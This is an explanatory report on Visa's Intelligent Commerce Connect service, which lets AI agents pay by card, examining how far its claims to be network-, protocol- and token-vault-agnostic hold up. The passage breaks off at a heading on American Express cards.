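# Visa's Network-, Protocol- and Token-Vault-Agnostic Strategy for Payments by AI Agents

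## How AI agents pay by card and what Visa announced in April 2026

Intelligent Commerce Connect ("Connect") is a service that lets AI agents pay by card and merchants accept those payments. Visa, the American company that runs one of the world's largest card networks, announced it on 8 April 2026. Connect is part of what payment companies call agentic commerce, in which an AI agent finds goods, and sometimes pays for them, on behalf of a person or a company. Visa (2026) described Connect as "network, protocol, and token vault-agnostic", meaning that it also works with other networks' cards, with agent protocols that other companies wrote, and with card details that other companies store.

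### An ordinary card payment

Suppose someone buys running shoes for $120 from an online shop and pays with a Visa credit card. The bank that gave her the card is the issuer. The acquirer is the bank or payment firm that connects the shop to the card networks and pays it. Visa, as the card network, sets the rules that issuers and acquirers follow, and passes messages and money between them. Mastercard does the same for cards that carry its brand.

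When the buyer enters her card number and confirms the order, the shop's website sends the details to a gateway, which is software that passes a merchant's card payments to acquirers, whatever the card's brand. The acquirer sends a request to the network, which uses the first digits of the card number to route it to the right issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, that there is enough credit, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. It may also ask the buyer to prove who she is, for instance with a code sent to her phone. The issuer's approval or refusal goes back along the same path, usually within seconds.

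No money has moved at this point. Typically over the next day or two, the network calculates what the issuers owe the acquirers, the issuers pay, and the acquirer credits the shop with $120 minus a fee. The issuer, network and acquirer share that fee. If the shoes never arrive, or if the cardholder never ordered them, she can dispute the charge with her issuer, and the network's rules determine whether the shop or the issuer bears the loss.

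One company can hold several of these roles. Visa, for example, owns Cybersource, a gateway business. *Visa establishes an early position in agentic commerce infrastructure* (McKee, 2026), a report for the research firm 451 Research, notes that Visa has had a visible business in merchant payment software for more than 15 years. A gateway is of little use to a shop unless it also accepts other networks' cards, such as Mastercard's, so part of Visa was already handling those cards well before anyone built a shopping agent.

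### What changes when an agent pays

Many shopping agents don't handle payments. In the simplest arrangement that Visa describes to developers, the agent suggests products and the user clicks through to the seller's website to check out, where payment works as described above. When the agent completes the purchase itself, the issuer, network and acquirer are still involved, but the buyer is no longer at the checkout. This creates difficulties because merchants and issuers relied on the buyer's presence for much of their evidence that a payment was genuine. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), Pavan HS of Visa listed identity, payment credentials, fraud controls and service after the purchase among the questions that agents raise.

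To accept a payment, the merchant needs to know whose agent is making it. Online shops have spent years building defences against bots, because criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers and resellers use them to buy up scarce goods. These defences treat a shopping agent like any other bot. The usual remedy is for the agent to sign its requests digitally with a secret key, while a party the merchant trusts keeps a register for checking the signature. Visa runs one such register, the Visa Agent Registry Service, and uses it to validate an agent's signature when the agent requests a buyer's card credentials.

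The merchant also needs some assurance about what the buyer allowed. The purchase instruction provides this by recording what the agent may buy, with limits such as an amount and an expiry date. One sample request in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* is for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings, at no more than $150. If the agent tries to pay for a $165 pair, the payment can be refused for exceeding the recorded limit. If the buyer later disputes the purchase, it can be compared with the instruction.

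In that guide, the agent presents a list of matching products, and only after the customer picks one does it retrieve the card credentials and pay. The customer proves her identity with a passkey, a credential tied to her device and typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The first time a card is used with a particular device, the issuer can approve the pairing or require a further check, such as a one-time code or a confirmation in the bank's app. Later purchases with the same device and card can go ahead without the issuer repeating this step.

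Giving an agent the actual card number would be risky, because anyone who extracted it could try to spend with it elsewhere. The agent therefore works with a token, a value that stands in for the card number. A token vault is the secure store that links tokens to card details. Merchants and agent platforms (the companies that build or run shopping agents) often leave the vault to a specialist, partly because anyone who stores card numbers has to comply with PCI, the card industry's security standard. Some tokens come from a card network and others from a company that stores cards, and this difference has large consequences for Visa's claim about vaults.

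All these parties also need a common way to exchange the information. An agent protocol is a published set of messages that an agent, a merchant and a payment provider exchange about matters such as what is for sale, what the agent wants to order and how it will pay. Several companies have published protocols, but McKee found none dominant as of June 2026. A merchant that wants orders from several companies' agents could therefore need a separate integration for each protocol, in addition to integrating with the card networks and vaults involved.

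### The announcement of 8 April 2026

Visa offers Connect as a single project to replace those projects. A business connects once to the Visa Acceptance Platform, Visa's payment software for merchants and their providers, to get payment initiation, tokenization, spending controls and authentication. *Visa Unveils Agentic Commerce Platform for Merchants* (Nawrocki, 2026) describes how Connect handles a purchase. When an agent starts to buy something, Connect works out which of the buyer's cards to charge, swaps the card number for a token and sends the payment to the card's network. It also checks that the agent is acting within the user's limits before the merchant receives any credentials.

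Besides handling payments, Visa converts a merchant's product catalog into a format that AI agents can read and connects it to the agent platforms that Connect supports, so that agents can find, compare and recommend the merchant's goods. The buyer can then check out inside the AI platform without visiting the merchant's website.

Visa had three groups of customers in mind. Agent platforms, which Visa calls agent builders, can keep using the card details they already store with an outside vault company and can let their agents pay with both Visa and non-Visa cards. Merchants can accept payments that arrive through several agent protocols and can have their catalogs listed. Enablers, the third group, handle agent payments for merchants or agent platforms. For enablers that work for merchants, Visa offers to take over PCI compliance and "orchestration", which means routing each payment and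 coordinating the services it needs.

Visa's announcement was much more specific about protocols than about token vaults or card networks. Visa named four protocols: its own Trusted Agent Protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol. It referred to "major token vault providers" but named none. It promised that agents could pay with non-Visa cards, but named no other network and qualified the promise with a footnote, "Subject to availability", that gave no networks, countries or date. A merchant reading the release in April could have listed the protocols to try, but could not have told whether a customer's Mastercard or American Express card would work.

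Visa was not yet selling Connect generally. It was running a pilot with seven partners: Aldar, a property developer in the United Arab Emirates; AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business; and the smaller companies Diddo, Highnote, Mesh, Payabli and Sumvin. Aldar's interest gives some idea of what early agent payments look like. According to TechInformed, Visa had already been working with the company to let customers use AI agents to pay recurring fees such as real estate service charges, which is a good deal tamer than sending an agent out to shop. (Some later accounts misdate the launch; the newsletter searchlessai, for example, puts it on 20 April.)

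### Connect's place in Visa's range, and whether anyone can buy it

Connect is part of Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of services for agent payments. Visa introduced the set in late April 2025, about a year before Connect, to let AI developers connect their agents to its payment network. By September 2025, Visa had added a server that lets agents reach the platform through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and had begun piloting a toolkit for its merchant software (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

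An agent platform can still connect to Visa Intelligent Commerce directly, without Connect, but it must then meet requirements that Connect is meant to spare its customers. The direct route supports only Visa credentials. According to Visa's developer documentation as of December 2026, the platform must join Visa's token service, set up Visa's passkeys for its users, adopt the Trusted Agent Protocol and enter its agent in Visa's registry. Each buyer's card needs a Visa token before the first call. The developer then moves from a test environment to a certification environment to live payments, with Visa's approval at each step. Connecting to the test environment alone takes about ten business days. An intermediary can do much of this work for several agent platforms, but all the components are still Visa's.

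The April announcement was less of a break with Visa's earlier plans than the word "agnostic" might suggest, because the idea of reaching several networks through one connection predates the name Connect. Visa's developer guide for the Visa Acceptance Platform, which dates the pilot release to September 2025, calls the product "Intelligent Commerce" and lists connecting to multiple card networks with one integration as its first benefit. On a product page for the same platform, Visa also offers to enrol "leading payment card brands" and manage tokens across several payment networks. Connect looks like a continuation of this work under a new name, with protocols, outside vaults and catalogs added, though Visa has not explained how the two are related.

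Visa has kept adding products around Connect. At its Payments Forum in June 2026, Visa (2026) presented Agent Score, which lets merchants test whether AI agents can navigate a website, and a directory of agents and merchants it has verified as legitimate. It also announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring Visa payments into OpenAI's products. In November, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026), Visa said it would open its European "Agentic Ready" programme to merchants, acquirers and payment providers. All of these are separate from Connect, and news about one is not evidence about the others.

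On the day of the launch, Visa told Axios that it expected Connect to be generally available by June (*Visa unveils AI agent payment platform*, 2026), and Nawrocki gave the end of June. On 5 June, McKee still described Connect as a pilot. By then Visa had added one partner, Replit, whose customers build software with AI, and planned broader availability "throughout 2026". McKee's information was probably current, since Visa licensed the report for its own use. McKee also wrote that merchants can get Connect directly from Visa or from a partner, such as their acquirer, which may offer it under its own brand.

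Later public information about Connect is sparse. Ryan McInerney, Visa's chief executive, went through the company's new products for agent payments in his prepared remarks on Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 28 July, a month after Connect's expected June release, but did not mention Connect. In October, Visa reported nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), but that figure covers all of Visa, with no separate count for Connect. Visa may have widened access without announcing it, as software companies often do. Still, as of early December 2026 there is no clear public confirmation that Connect has left its pilot, so it seems safest to treat it as a pilot.

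### Three questions about "agnostic"

A company can call its product agnostic if the product accepts something from outside, even grudgingly. For merchants, agent platforms and Visa's competitors, a good deal more hangs on how it accepts it. It therefore helps to put the same three questions to Visa's claims about networks, protocols and vaults:

1. Compatibility: does Connect work with the outside network, protocol or vault at all?
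2. Equal terms: does it do so on the same terms as with Visa's own, including features, price, effort and protection against fraud?
3. Independence: can a purchase be completed with no Visa counterpart involved?

Connect runs on Visa's software, so Visa is involved in every purchase that goes through it. "Counterpart" here means only Visa's own version of an outside service: the Visa network when the buyer has a Mastercard, the Trusted Agent Protocol when the agent uses another company's protocol, or Visa's card store when the agent platform keeps its cards with someone else.

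If Connect can read from an outside company's vault, it is compatible with an agent platform that stores its users' cards there. But Visa's developer guide for the Visa Acceptance Platform requires a business to set up Visa's passkey service before its agents can send any requests, and that service works only for cards that have a token in Visa's own store, the Token Management Service. If Connect applies the same rule, the platform would have to create an entry with Visa for every card it already keeps elsewhere. The platform would then not be independent of Visa's store, because its agents could not buy anything until that store held the card too. It would also be doubtful that the platform was on equal terms with one that had used Visa's store from the start, because it would have to maintain two sets of records instead of one and update both whenever a card expired or a bank replaced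 it. The guide was written before Visa announced Connect, so the rule may not carry over, but Visa could impose it and still truthfully advertise that Connect works with outside vaults.

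## Using card details stored outside Visa

An agent platform may already store thousands of customers' cards with an outside company. Visa calls Connect "token vault-agnostic", meaning that such platforms can keep that arrangement. How much this helps them depends on the difference between a vault token and a network token.

### Vault tokens and network tokens

A vault token is a substitute for a card number, issued by a company that stores card details. The platform sends the company a card number and gets back a token, such as a string of random characters, which it saves in its own database. When the customer buys something, the platform sends the token to the vault company, which looks up the card number and passes it on for payment. Only the vault company can do this lookup, so a bank couldn't use the token itself.

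Visa can convert a token from its own vault, the Token Management Service (TMS), back into the card number at the time of payment and send that number to the issuer, according to the *Token Management Service Developer Guide* (last revised in July 2026). The token protects the business's database, but the card number still travels through the payment system.

A network token also keeps the card number out of most of that path. The card network issues the token, and VGS, an independent vault company, notes that it often resembles a normal card number, so existing payment systems can handle it. The gateway and the acquirer pass the token along, and the network or the issuer converts it back to the card number. The network maintains the link between token and card, so it can update the link when a bank replaces an expired card, and the customer doesn't have to enter the new number. Visa also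 lists better approval rates for stored cards as a benefit.

Businesses often use both kinds of token at once. TMS can create a TMS token for a card, obtain a network token for the same card and link the two. The business stores the TMS token, and the network token is sent with the payment. A platform can therefore pay with network tokens without storing any in its own database.

If that platform moves to another vault company, its TMS tokens become useless because the new company can't look them up. The card network can still read the network tokens, but the new company normally has to request its own. Visa says the new company needs at least the card number and expiry date to do this. So whichever kind of token a platform pays with, it usually needs to get the card numbers out of its current vault to change provider.

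### Token requestors and cryptograms

The new company can't simply take over the old network tokens because a network issues them to a particular token requestor, a company registered to request tokens. Visa makes requestors accept its participation rules, and a token can be limited to one device, one online merchant or a set number of purchases. Visa describes tighter limits for agents, with tokens that are bound to one agent and work only when that agent buys something for the user. This protects well against theft, but it also makes a token issued for one company's agent of little use to another's.

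The registration may belong to someone other than the platform. On the direct route to Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa gives the token requestor ID either to the agent platform or to an enabler that represents several platforms. Platforms that go through an enabler have no ID of their own.

Even the right requestor usually needs a cryptogram as well as the token to buy anything. A cryptogram is a one-time code that shows that this use of the token is genuine, and Visa requires one whenever the customer initiates the purchase. With TMS, the business sends Visa its TMS token. TMS finds the matching network token, requests a cryptogram from the card's network, and returns both to the business, which then starts the payment. An agent may not check out immediately, and a sample request in Visa's Intelligent Commerce guide sets a lifetime of 10,080 minutes (one week) for the one-time data.

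A vault that only stores card numbers can't produce a cryptogram. To support agent payments that use network tokens, it needs a connection to the card's network or must send the card number to a company that has one.

Several outside vaults have had such a connection to Visa for some time. IXOPAY reports that the vault company TokenEx supports Visa network tokens through the Token ID service. Another vault company, Skyflow, uses the same service, which The Paypers' *Skyflow expands collab with Visa to enforce network tokenization* identifies as a Visa product. American Banker's *Visa Token Service adds major scale through partnership push* reports that Visa also signed up 20 gateways and acquirers to request Visa tokens for stored cards in addition to using their own tokens. Visa therefore has long experience supplying tokens for cards stored by other companies, which makes its promise about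 Connect technically believable. In each arrangement, though, the outside company still gets its Visa tokens from Visa.

### How a vault locks in its customers

A vault company can keep a customer without a harsh contract because leaving is laborious and risky. The customer needs the old company's cooperation to get the card numbers and a PCI-compliant place to send them. It then has to match every new token to the right person while purchases continue and people add and remove cards. If some cards fail to transfer, their owners have to enter them again, and some people won't bother.

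Whether a business controls its vault also depends on who owns it. In TMS, a vault's owner can let other merchant accounts create and use tokens there, but all the data in the vault, including those tokens, belongs to the owner. If the owner removes an account, that account loses access to every token in the vault, even those it created. If a platform joins through an enabler, the enabler could own the vault, and the platform would then lose access to the cards if it left the enabler.

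Visa also warns that merchants can't currently merge vaults. The warning appears in its instructions for setting up vaults within TMS, and it means that a business with two TMS vaults can't combine them. A business can still add cards from elsewhere by sending TMS the card numbers, so the warning doesn't contradict the claim about Connect.

### The purchase sequence in Visa's guide

The most detailed public account of how an agent pays through the Visa Acceptance Platform is Visa's Intelligent Commerce guide, whose last listed revision is from December 2025, four months before the announcement of Connect. In the guide, a first purchase goes as follows:

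1. Enroll the card. The platform sends the card number to TMS, which stores it and returns an "instrument identifier", Visa's name for a vault token that stands for a card number. The platform then uses this identifier to enroll the card for agent purchases, along with details of the user and her device. The enrollment is pending until she verifies her identity.
2. Authenticate the user. She confirms what she wants the agent to do, using a passkey that Visa has registered for her device and card.
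3. Register the purchase instruction. The platform sends Visa a description of the purchase, an amount above which to decline it and an expiry time. Visa returns an instruction ID, which the platform has to save.
4. Retrieve the credential. The agent shows the user a list of products, and she chooses one, along with the card she wants to use. The platform sends Visa the instruction ID, the merchant's name, country and web address, and the total price. Visa then retrieves the tokenized card.
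5. Pay. The agent completes the purchase with the tokenized card, through the platform's own payment system.
6. Confirm. The platform reports the merchant and the amount to Visa, and Visa marks the transaction as completed.

The user authenticates before she has seen any products, so she is approving an instruction with a price limit rather than a particular pair of shoes. Yet a passkey request must include a merchant's name, its web address and a total amount. Visa doesn't explain what a platform should enter before the user has chosen anything. Presumably the platform would give its own name and the spending limit. In Visa's product description for the direct route, a customer named Julie picks her shoes before using her passkey, so she knows what she is buying when she approves it.

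The passkey also affects who pays for fraud. Visa says payments authenticated this way can qualify for a "liability shift", which generally means the issuer bears the loss from a fraudulent purchase instead of the merchant. If cards in an outside vault couldn't use the passkey service, merchants might have less protection when agents paid with them, even if the payments went through. The passkey service was still in a pilot when Visa last revised the guide, and Visa warned developers to expect bugs.

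The guide also has gaps. For example, Visa's sample response to a credential request contains only reference numbers and the word "COMPLETED", with no token or cryptogram. Another sample, in the passkey instructions, includes both, so developers can work out roughly what to expect, but they would need the full technical reference or Visa's help to build the connection.

### Running shoes at $149 and $151

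Take the guide's request for running shoes at no more than $150. Suppose that the user pays with a Visa card which her agent platform already keeps in an outside vault, and that the platform follows the guide. By the time she sees a list of shoes, several parties hold a piece of the purchase:

| Item | Where it is stored |
|---|---|
| Card number | The outside vault and TMS, as well as the issuer |
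| Vault tokens for the card | The platform's database, which needs the outside vault's token and the TMS identifier |
| Network token | TMS, linked to the TMS identifier; Visa's network keeps the link to the card number |
| Passkey | The secret part on the user's device, with a registration at Visa for that device and card |
| Purchase instruction, including the $150 limit | Visa, with the instruction ID in the platform's database |
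| The user's conversation with the agent | The agent platform |

Visa describes two price checks as part of a product still in development. It first compares the platform's credential request with the user's instruction, and later compares the merchant's payment request with the platform's credential request. If the shoes cost $149, which is within the user's limit, the platform requests a credential for that amount and Visa releases it. The shop then requests $149 through its acquirer. The amounts match, so the purchase can go to the issuer for the usual credit and fraud decision.

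At $151, the first check should fail, and the agent should never get the credential. Visa requires the platform to send a `declineThreshold`, but its guide has no sample refusal or explanation of what happens when a purchase exceeds the threshold, so it isn't clear whether Visa itself always declines the request. The agent could ask the user whether she wants to spend the extra dollar. If she agrees, the platform can update the instruction with a higher limit, and it must include details of her verification.

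A harder case is a pair that costs $149 before the shop adds $2 for delivery. An agent that included delivery would request $151 and fail the first check. An agent that overlooked it would get a credential for $149, and the shop would then try to charge $151. The second check should catch this, but Visa doesn't say whether it allows small differences, which are common in online shopping. The check also depends on Visa seeing the merchant's payment request, which it does for Visa cards but may not for other networks' cards.

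Visa also needs to know that the right shop is charging the card. The agent and the shop's acquirer may identify the shop differently. Visa says a way of linking the two identifiers "must be available", which suggests that this part was unfinished when Visa wrote the description.

The price is easier to check than the rest of the instruction. If the agent paid $149 for white shoes in size 9 instead of black ones in size 10.5, both price checks would pass. The platform can put the color, size and ratings in the description, but the description is free text, and the product details in the later request for a credential are optional. The customer would probably discover such a mistake only when the shoes arrived.

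### Whether Connect is vault-agnostic

In its announcement of 8 April, Visa promised that agent platforms could use their "existing credential infrastructure" and avoid being locked into a single vault or vendor. Under the heading "token vault providers", it was talking about companies that store cards. But the wording soon changed. In a release for Pakistan dated 20 April, Visa wrote that Connect works with "major network token providers", and Visa's South African version used the same phrase a day later. (The Pakistani release also has Visa unveiling Connect "today", which may be how some accounts came to misdate the launch.)

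A network token provider doesn't necessarily store a platform's card details. In one process in Visa's TMS guide, the provider issues a network token when TMS requests one. If Visa used the term the same way in its April regional releases, it promised only that Connect can get tokens from several networks, and a platform might still have to move its card details into TMS. But both releases still call Connect "token vault-agnostic", so the reference to network token providers may just be careless editing. In June, McKee wrote that Visa was positioning Connect to reach several "token providers", which could mean either companies that issue tokens or companies that store card details.

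The Intelligent Commerce guide gives a platform more reason to worry, because the platform would have to put its cards in TMS even if Visa dropped the guide's passkey rule. It needs a TMS identifier to enroll a card and to register an instruction. The reliance on TMS dates back to the pilot. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* (2025), the September version for Visa's gateway business, already has TMS tokenizing each card at enrollment, two months before Visa added the passkey instructions.

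Still, there are good reasons to think Connect could work differently. In the guide, the agent pays through the platform's own payment system, whereas Nawrocki describes Connect as choosing the card and routing the payment itself, so Connect isn't just the old pilot renamed. Visa's services for agents also don't inherently need TMS. Visa's stated requirements for the direct route include a Visa network token and a passkey, but not TMS. So an outside vault that can obtain Visa network tokens might be able to supply what Connect needs.

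Visa could support outside vaults in at least three ways:

- Copying: the outside vault sends each card number to TMS, and both companies store it from then on.
- Forwarding: the outside vault sends the card number whenever the agent makes a purchase. Connect exchanges it for a network token without keeping it.
- Outside tokenization: the vault obtains the network token and cryptogram itself and passes them to Connect.

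Any of these would justify saying that Connect works with outside vaults, but their practical consequences would be very different. Copying, which is what the guide's rules would amount to, would not make the platform independent of TMS. Forwarding leaves the outside vault as the only permanent store, but the platform then depends on two companies' systems working at the moment of purchase. Outside tokenization comes closest to independence from TMS. A Visa card's token would still come from Visa's network, but that would be true whichever vault the platform used, because it follows from the card's brand.

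Visa has not said publicly which of these it uses. No developer guide for Connect appears to be public, and Visa hasn't named any outside vault that Connect supports. The TMS guide has had four listed revisions from April to July 2026, with additions on network tokens and authentication, but the revision notes don't mention Connect or outside vaults. Visa does let businesses add tokens to TMS from Apple Pay, Google Pay, Samsung Pay and a few similar payment services, but its list of sources includes no independent vault.

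It seems likely that Connect can work with at least some outside vaults, since Visa has said so and the technology is familiar. There is much less reason to believe that it supports them on equal terms with TMS. A platform would need to know whether its users' cards can have passkeys without a copy in TMS, who the token requestor would be, and whether Visa charges extra for cards it doesn't store. Visa may well answer these questions privately for its pilot partners.

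### Cards stored with an independent vault or with Stripe

A platform that stores its card details with an independent vault probably has the best chance of keeping them there. VGS, one such vault, calls itself a "preferred partner" for the Visa Intelligent Commerce program and advertises portable tokens that AI companies can send to third parties. This shows that VGS and Visa are working together on agent payments, but VGS may not work with Connect, which is only one part of that program.

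If Connect follows the guide's rules and the platform must also store its cards in TMS, network tokens would save the platform some of the updating when banks replace cards. But the platform would still have to make sure that a card a user deletes from one store is also deleted from the other.

The platform could avoid TMS by using the direct route through an enabler, possibly the vault company itself if Visa has approved it for that role. The enabler would hold the token requestor ID and manage the Visa tokens. If the vault had requested its existing network tokens for ordinary online sales, it would probably need new ones, because Visa requires the enabler to set the requestor type to `AI_AGENT` when registering a platform for this purpose, and it ties agent tokens to a specific agent. Some cards might not qualify, since Visa accepts only cards that it can tokenize and that are enrolled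 in its current token system. The platform would also depend on the enabler's registration, which is a milder form of the lock-in it was trying to avoid.

Stripe is a harder case because it processes payments as well as storing card details. A platform that uses Stripe for both may have only Stripe's tokens in its database, and Connect can't turn those into card numbers without Stripe's help. Stripe would have to transfer the numbers in bulk, forward them for each purchase or supply network tokens that Connect could use. Whether Stripe would help may depend on how it sees Connect. McKee notes that Stripe has itself moved toward coordinating payments by AI agents, so Visa would be asking Stripe to help a Stripe customer use a competing service.

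Visa names the Machine Payments Protocol, which McKee attributes to Stripe, among the protocols that Connect supports. However, Connect can read a purchase request written in that protocol without having access to cards stored in Stripe's vault. A platform that stores its cards with Stripe would need confirmation from both companies before it could count on leaving them there.

### Leaving Visa after a year

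If a platform stores its users' cards in TMS, sells through Connect and later moves to a competitor, its TMS tokens won't work there. Visa's terms for network tokens obtained through TMS also forbid the platform from keeping a record that links those tokens to card numbers. Visa or the relevant card network can, at its sole discretion, ask the platform to delete any of the network tokens, and the platform must make reasonable efforts to comply. Even without such a request, the competitor would normally need its own tokens.

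The platform therefore needs the card numbers. Visa explains in the onboarding instructions of its Intelligent Commerce guide that TMS can return unmasked payment information if the business has set up an extra layer of encryption. This suggests that a business with the right permissions can get full card numbers out of TMS, though Visa presents the option as a security feature, not as a way to move to another provider. The platform would have to meet the PCI standard to receive the numbers, or arrange for the new vault to receive them directly. It would also need the vault to be in its own name. Visa's public guides don't give a procedure, deadline or price for a bulk export.

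Moving the card numbers to a new provider would probably still leave some things behind. Visa registers a passkey for a particular combination of device and card within its own service, so users would most likely have to verify themselves again with the new provider. Visa also holds the purchase instructions, which the platform would need as evidence of what a customer had allowed the agent to buy, and she might dispute a purchase weeks after the platform had left. The guide requires the platform to save the instruction IDs, but these only refer to Visa's records, so it would be wise to keep copies of the instructions themselves from the start.

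India would be especially difficult. The Reserve Bank of India doesn't let Indian merchants store card numbers, and Visa tells them to use network tokens instead. A merchant there might have no card numbers to transfer, and would have to ask its customers to add their cards again unless the networks helped it replace the tokens.

Switching would be much easier for a platform that had kept its outside vault throughout the year. The vault would still hold the card numbers, the platform's database would still hold the vault tokens, and the platform could connect the vault to the new provider without asking Visa for an export. Maintaining two stores is a nuisance while the platform uses Connect, but it might be worthwhile if the platform isn't sure it will stay.

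## Paying with cards that are not Visa's

Wherever an agent platform stores its users' cards, many will belong to networks other than Visa's. Visa calls Connect "network-agnostic", meaning that a business can submit an agent's payment through one integration whatever the card's brand, and Connect handles the differences between networks. Which networks can carry the payment still depends on the card.

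According to Visa's April announcement, Connect uses the Visa Intelligent Commerce APIs for Visa cards and "other networks' APIs" for the rest. (An API is a set of requests that one company's software can send to another's.) If the woman buying running shoes pays with a Mastercard, Connect may prepare the payment, but Mastercard's network carries it to her bank. Mastercard's rules also determine who bears the loss if she disputes the charge.

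### Acceptance, routing and replacement

People can easily read more into "network-agnostic" than Visa has promised, because the term could cover any of these:

- Acceptance: a merchant takes a rival network's card, and the rival's network carries the payment.
- Routing: a card works on more than one network, and someone chooses which of them carries a particular payment.
- Replacement: Visa's network carries a payment from a card that would otherwise have used a rival's network.

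Visa has promised acceptance. Nawrocki writes that Connect sends each payment through "the relevant network", which sounds like routing, but most credit cards work on only one network, so there is nothing to choose. (Payment companies also say "routing" when they choose between acquirers. That can change what the merchant pays, but the network stays the same.)

Visa's terms suggest that it is not replacing other card networks. A business that gets another network's token through Visa's card store, TMS, may use it only for payments that the same network authorizes, clears and settles, unless that network's rules allow something else. For example, a business could not use a Mastercard token to send a payment over Visa's network without Mastercard's permission. Visa also requires the business to follow the other network's rules as if it were using the card number itself.

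Visa could still take payments from Mastercard if a buyer had stored cards from both networks and Connect charged the Visa card instead of the Mastercard. In the pilot the buyer would pick the card herself, but Nawrocki says Connect identifies "the appropriate payment credential", and Visa hasn't explained publicly what makes a credential appropriate. It may simply be the card she chose. But if Connect had any discretion, a preference for Visa cards would hurt Mastercard even though every Mastercard payment still ran on Mastercard's network. There is no evidence of such a preference, but a rival would want to know how Connect selects the card.

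### Cybersource and the pilot of 2025

Visa has handled its rivals' cards since at least 2010, when it bought Cybersource. TMS can store about 75 types of card, according to Visa's guide. They include Mastercard, American Express, Discover, JCB and China UnionPay, national schemes such as India's RuPay and Brazil's Elo, and store cards from Walmart and Sears. The list also includes Solo and Laser, British and Irish debit cards that banks withdrew more than a decade ago, so a card's presence on it doesn't show that an agent can pay with that card today.

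Network tokens took longer because each network issues its own. Cybersource called its access "brand-agnostic" in *A guide to network tokenisation* (2022), although it offered tokens only for Visa and Mastercard and said American Express and Discover would follow soon. Visa added American Express to the set-up instructions in July 2025, according to the revision notes in its *Token Management Service*. A year later, the instructions still had no entry for Discover. Since Visa's gateway business used "agnostic" for a service that covered two networks, the word alone is weak evidence of how many Connect covers.

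Visa extended the idea to agents in the September 2025 pilot. According to Cybersource's version of the pilot guide, developers' agents could tokenize "any card type supported by TMS". That sentence doesn't appear in the December 2025 guide for the Visa Acceptance Platform. Visa may have decided that it was too broad, since TMS can store many cards that it can't get network tokens for, or an editor may just have cut it.

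Visa announced in April 2026 that Connect initiates the payment itself, whereas in the pilot a Mastercard was useful only if the agent platform's own payment system already accepted Mastercard. Visa also mentioned other networks' APIs, which do not appear in either pilot guide.

Visa's phrase "other networks' APIs" is ambiguous. It could mean the networks' ordinary token services, which Cybersource was using well before the pilot. A Mastercard purchase would then reach the buyer's bank as a normal tokenized online payment, with no sign that an agent made it. It could also mean the services that other networks are building for agents. McKee notes that Mastercard and American Express have both announced such initiatives. If Connect uses those services, the bank might also receive evidence about the agent and what the buyer had allowed.

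### Documented support for each network

Visa has still not published a list of the networks and countries that Connect supports, or of the agent features that come with each network. Some coverage made the offer sound broader than it was. Nawrocki's article, for instance, has a section headed "Available for Any Credit Card", despite the availability footnote in Visa's announcement. The best substitute for a list is the public documentation for TMS and the pilot, which covers the main American networks unevenly:

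| Documented feature | Visa | Mastercard | American Express | Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in TMS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set-up steps for network tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-time code used with the token | Cryptogram | Cryptogram | Changing security code | Not stated |
| Card picture for the agent to display | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passkey instructions | Yes | No | No | No |
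| Sample agent purchase | Yes | No | No | No |

The token features are fairly mature. Cybersource describes the one-time codes in the documentation for its software library. Its *Network Tokenization Integration Guidance* includes a worked example in which TMS returns an active Mastercard token, with the last four digits of the underlying card so that the customer can recognize it. The same document shows that a single integration has limits, because a merchant needs a separate token requestor ID from each network whose tokens it wants to use. Cybersource handles the applications, but each network decides whom to register.

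Visa's examples for the agent features, however, rely on its own technology. In the sample enrollment, the token comes from the Visa Token Service and the passkey is a Visa Payment Passkey. The sample purchase requests a `TAVV`, Visa's type of cryptogram. The instructions for verifying the buyer also use the Visa Token Service, so a developer who followed the guide exactly could not verify a buyer who wanted to pay with a Mastercard.

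Connect may still accept cards from other networks, even though the guide's examples use Visa's. Companies tend to write examples for their own products, and the guide is older than Connect. The requests also have separate fields for the token provider, the passkey provider and the type of one-time code, which Visa would have little need for if its own services were the only possible values. But Visa has documented its own cards better. A developer could work out most of the steps of an agent payment with a Visa card from the public guide, but would need private help from Visa to do the same with a Mastercard.

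Availability in each country will probably depend on the companies that process merchants' payments as well as on Visa. Visa's TMS guide lists 25 processing connections, which handle different cards. For example, the entry for SIX includes JCB and China UnionPay but not American Express, while the entry for Comercio Latino includes Brazil's Elo and Hipercard. Pakistan, where Visa issued its own release about Connect, has a national card scheme called PayPak. PayPak is on the list of cards that TMS can store, but the list doesn't show whether an agent could pay with one.

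### A Mastercard credit card

Connect very probably works with Mastercard credit cards, at least in some countries. TMS can store the card, get a Mastercard token and request a cryptogram, and the acquirer can then send the payment to Mastercard as usual. Visa hasn't named Mastercard, but it would be odd for Visa to promise support for non-Visa cards and leave out its largest American rival.

Equal terms are harder to establish, starting with the liability shift that Visa's passkey can bring. Visa says that a buyer who registers its passkey once can use it across Visa's services for online payments, but this doesn't extend to other networks. Mastercard has its own payment passkey, which issuers have to sign up for and which isn't necessarily available in every region. The buyer might therefore have to register her phone separately for her Mastercard, or might find that her bank doesn't offer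 the passkey. Mastercard would decide whether the merchant got any protection against fraud.

Some controls should work equally well with a Visa card or a Mastercard. For example, Connect could compare the price with the user's limit without contacting any card network. The later check against the amount the merchant charges is harder with a Mastercard, because Visa would see that amount only if the merchant's payment also went through Visa's software.

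The issuer may also get less information. In June 2026, Visa said it was adding details about the transaction type and the payer to its tokens, and a signal of how far the issuer should trust each token, based on the token's history. These improvements apply to Visa tokens, so an issuer deciding whether to approve a Mastercard payment would depend on whatever information Mastercard provides.

Paying with a Mastercard does not involve the Visa network, because Mastercard issues the token and carries the payment. If Connect kept the pilot's rules, the card would still need an entry in TMS, but that would limit Visa's openness to outside vaults rather than to outside networks.

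### An American Express card

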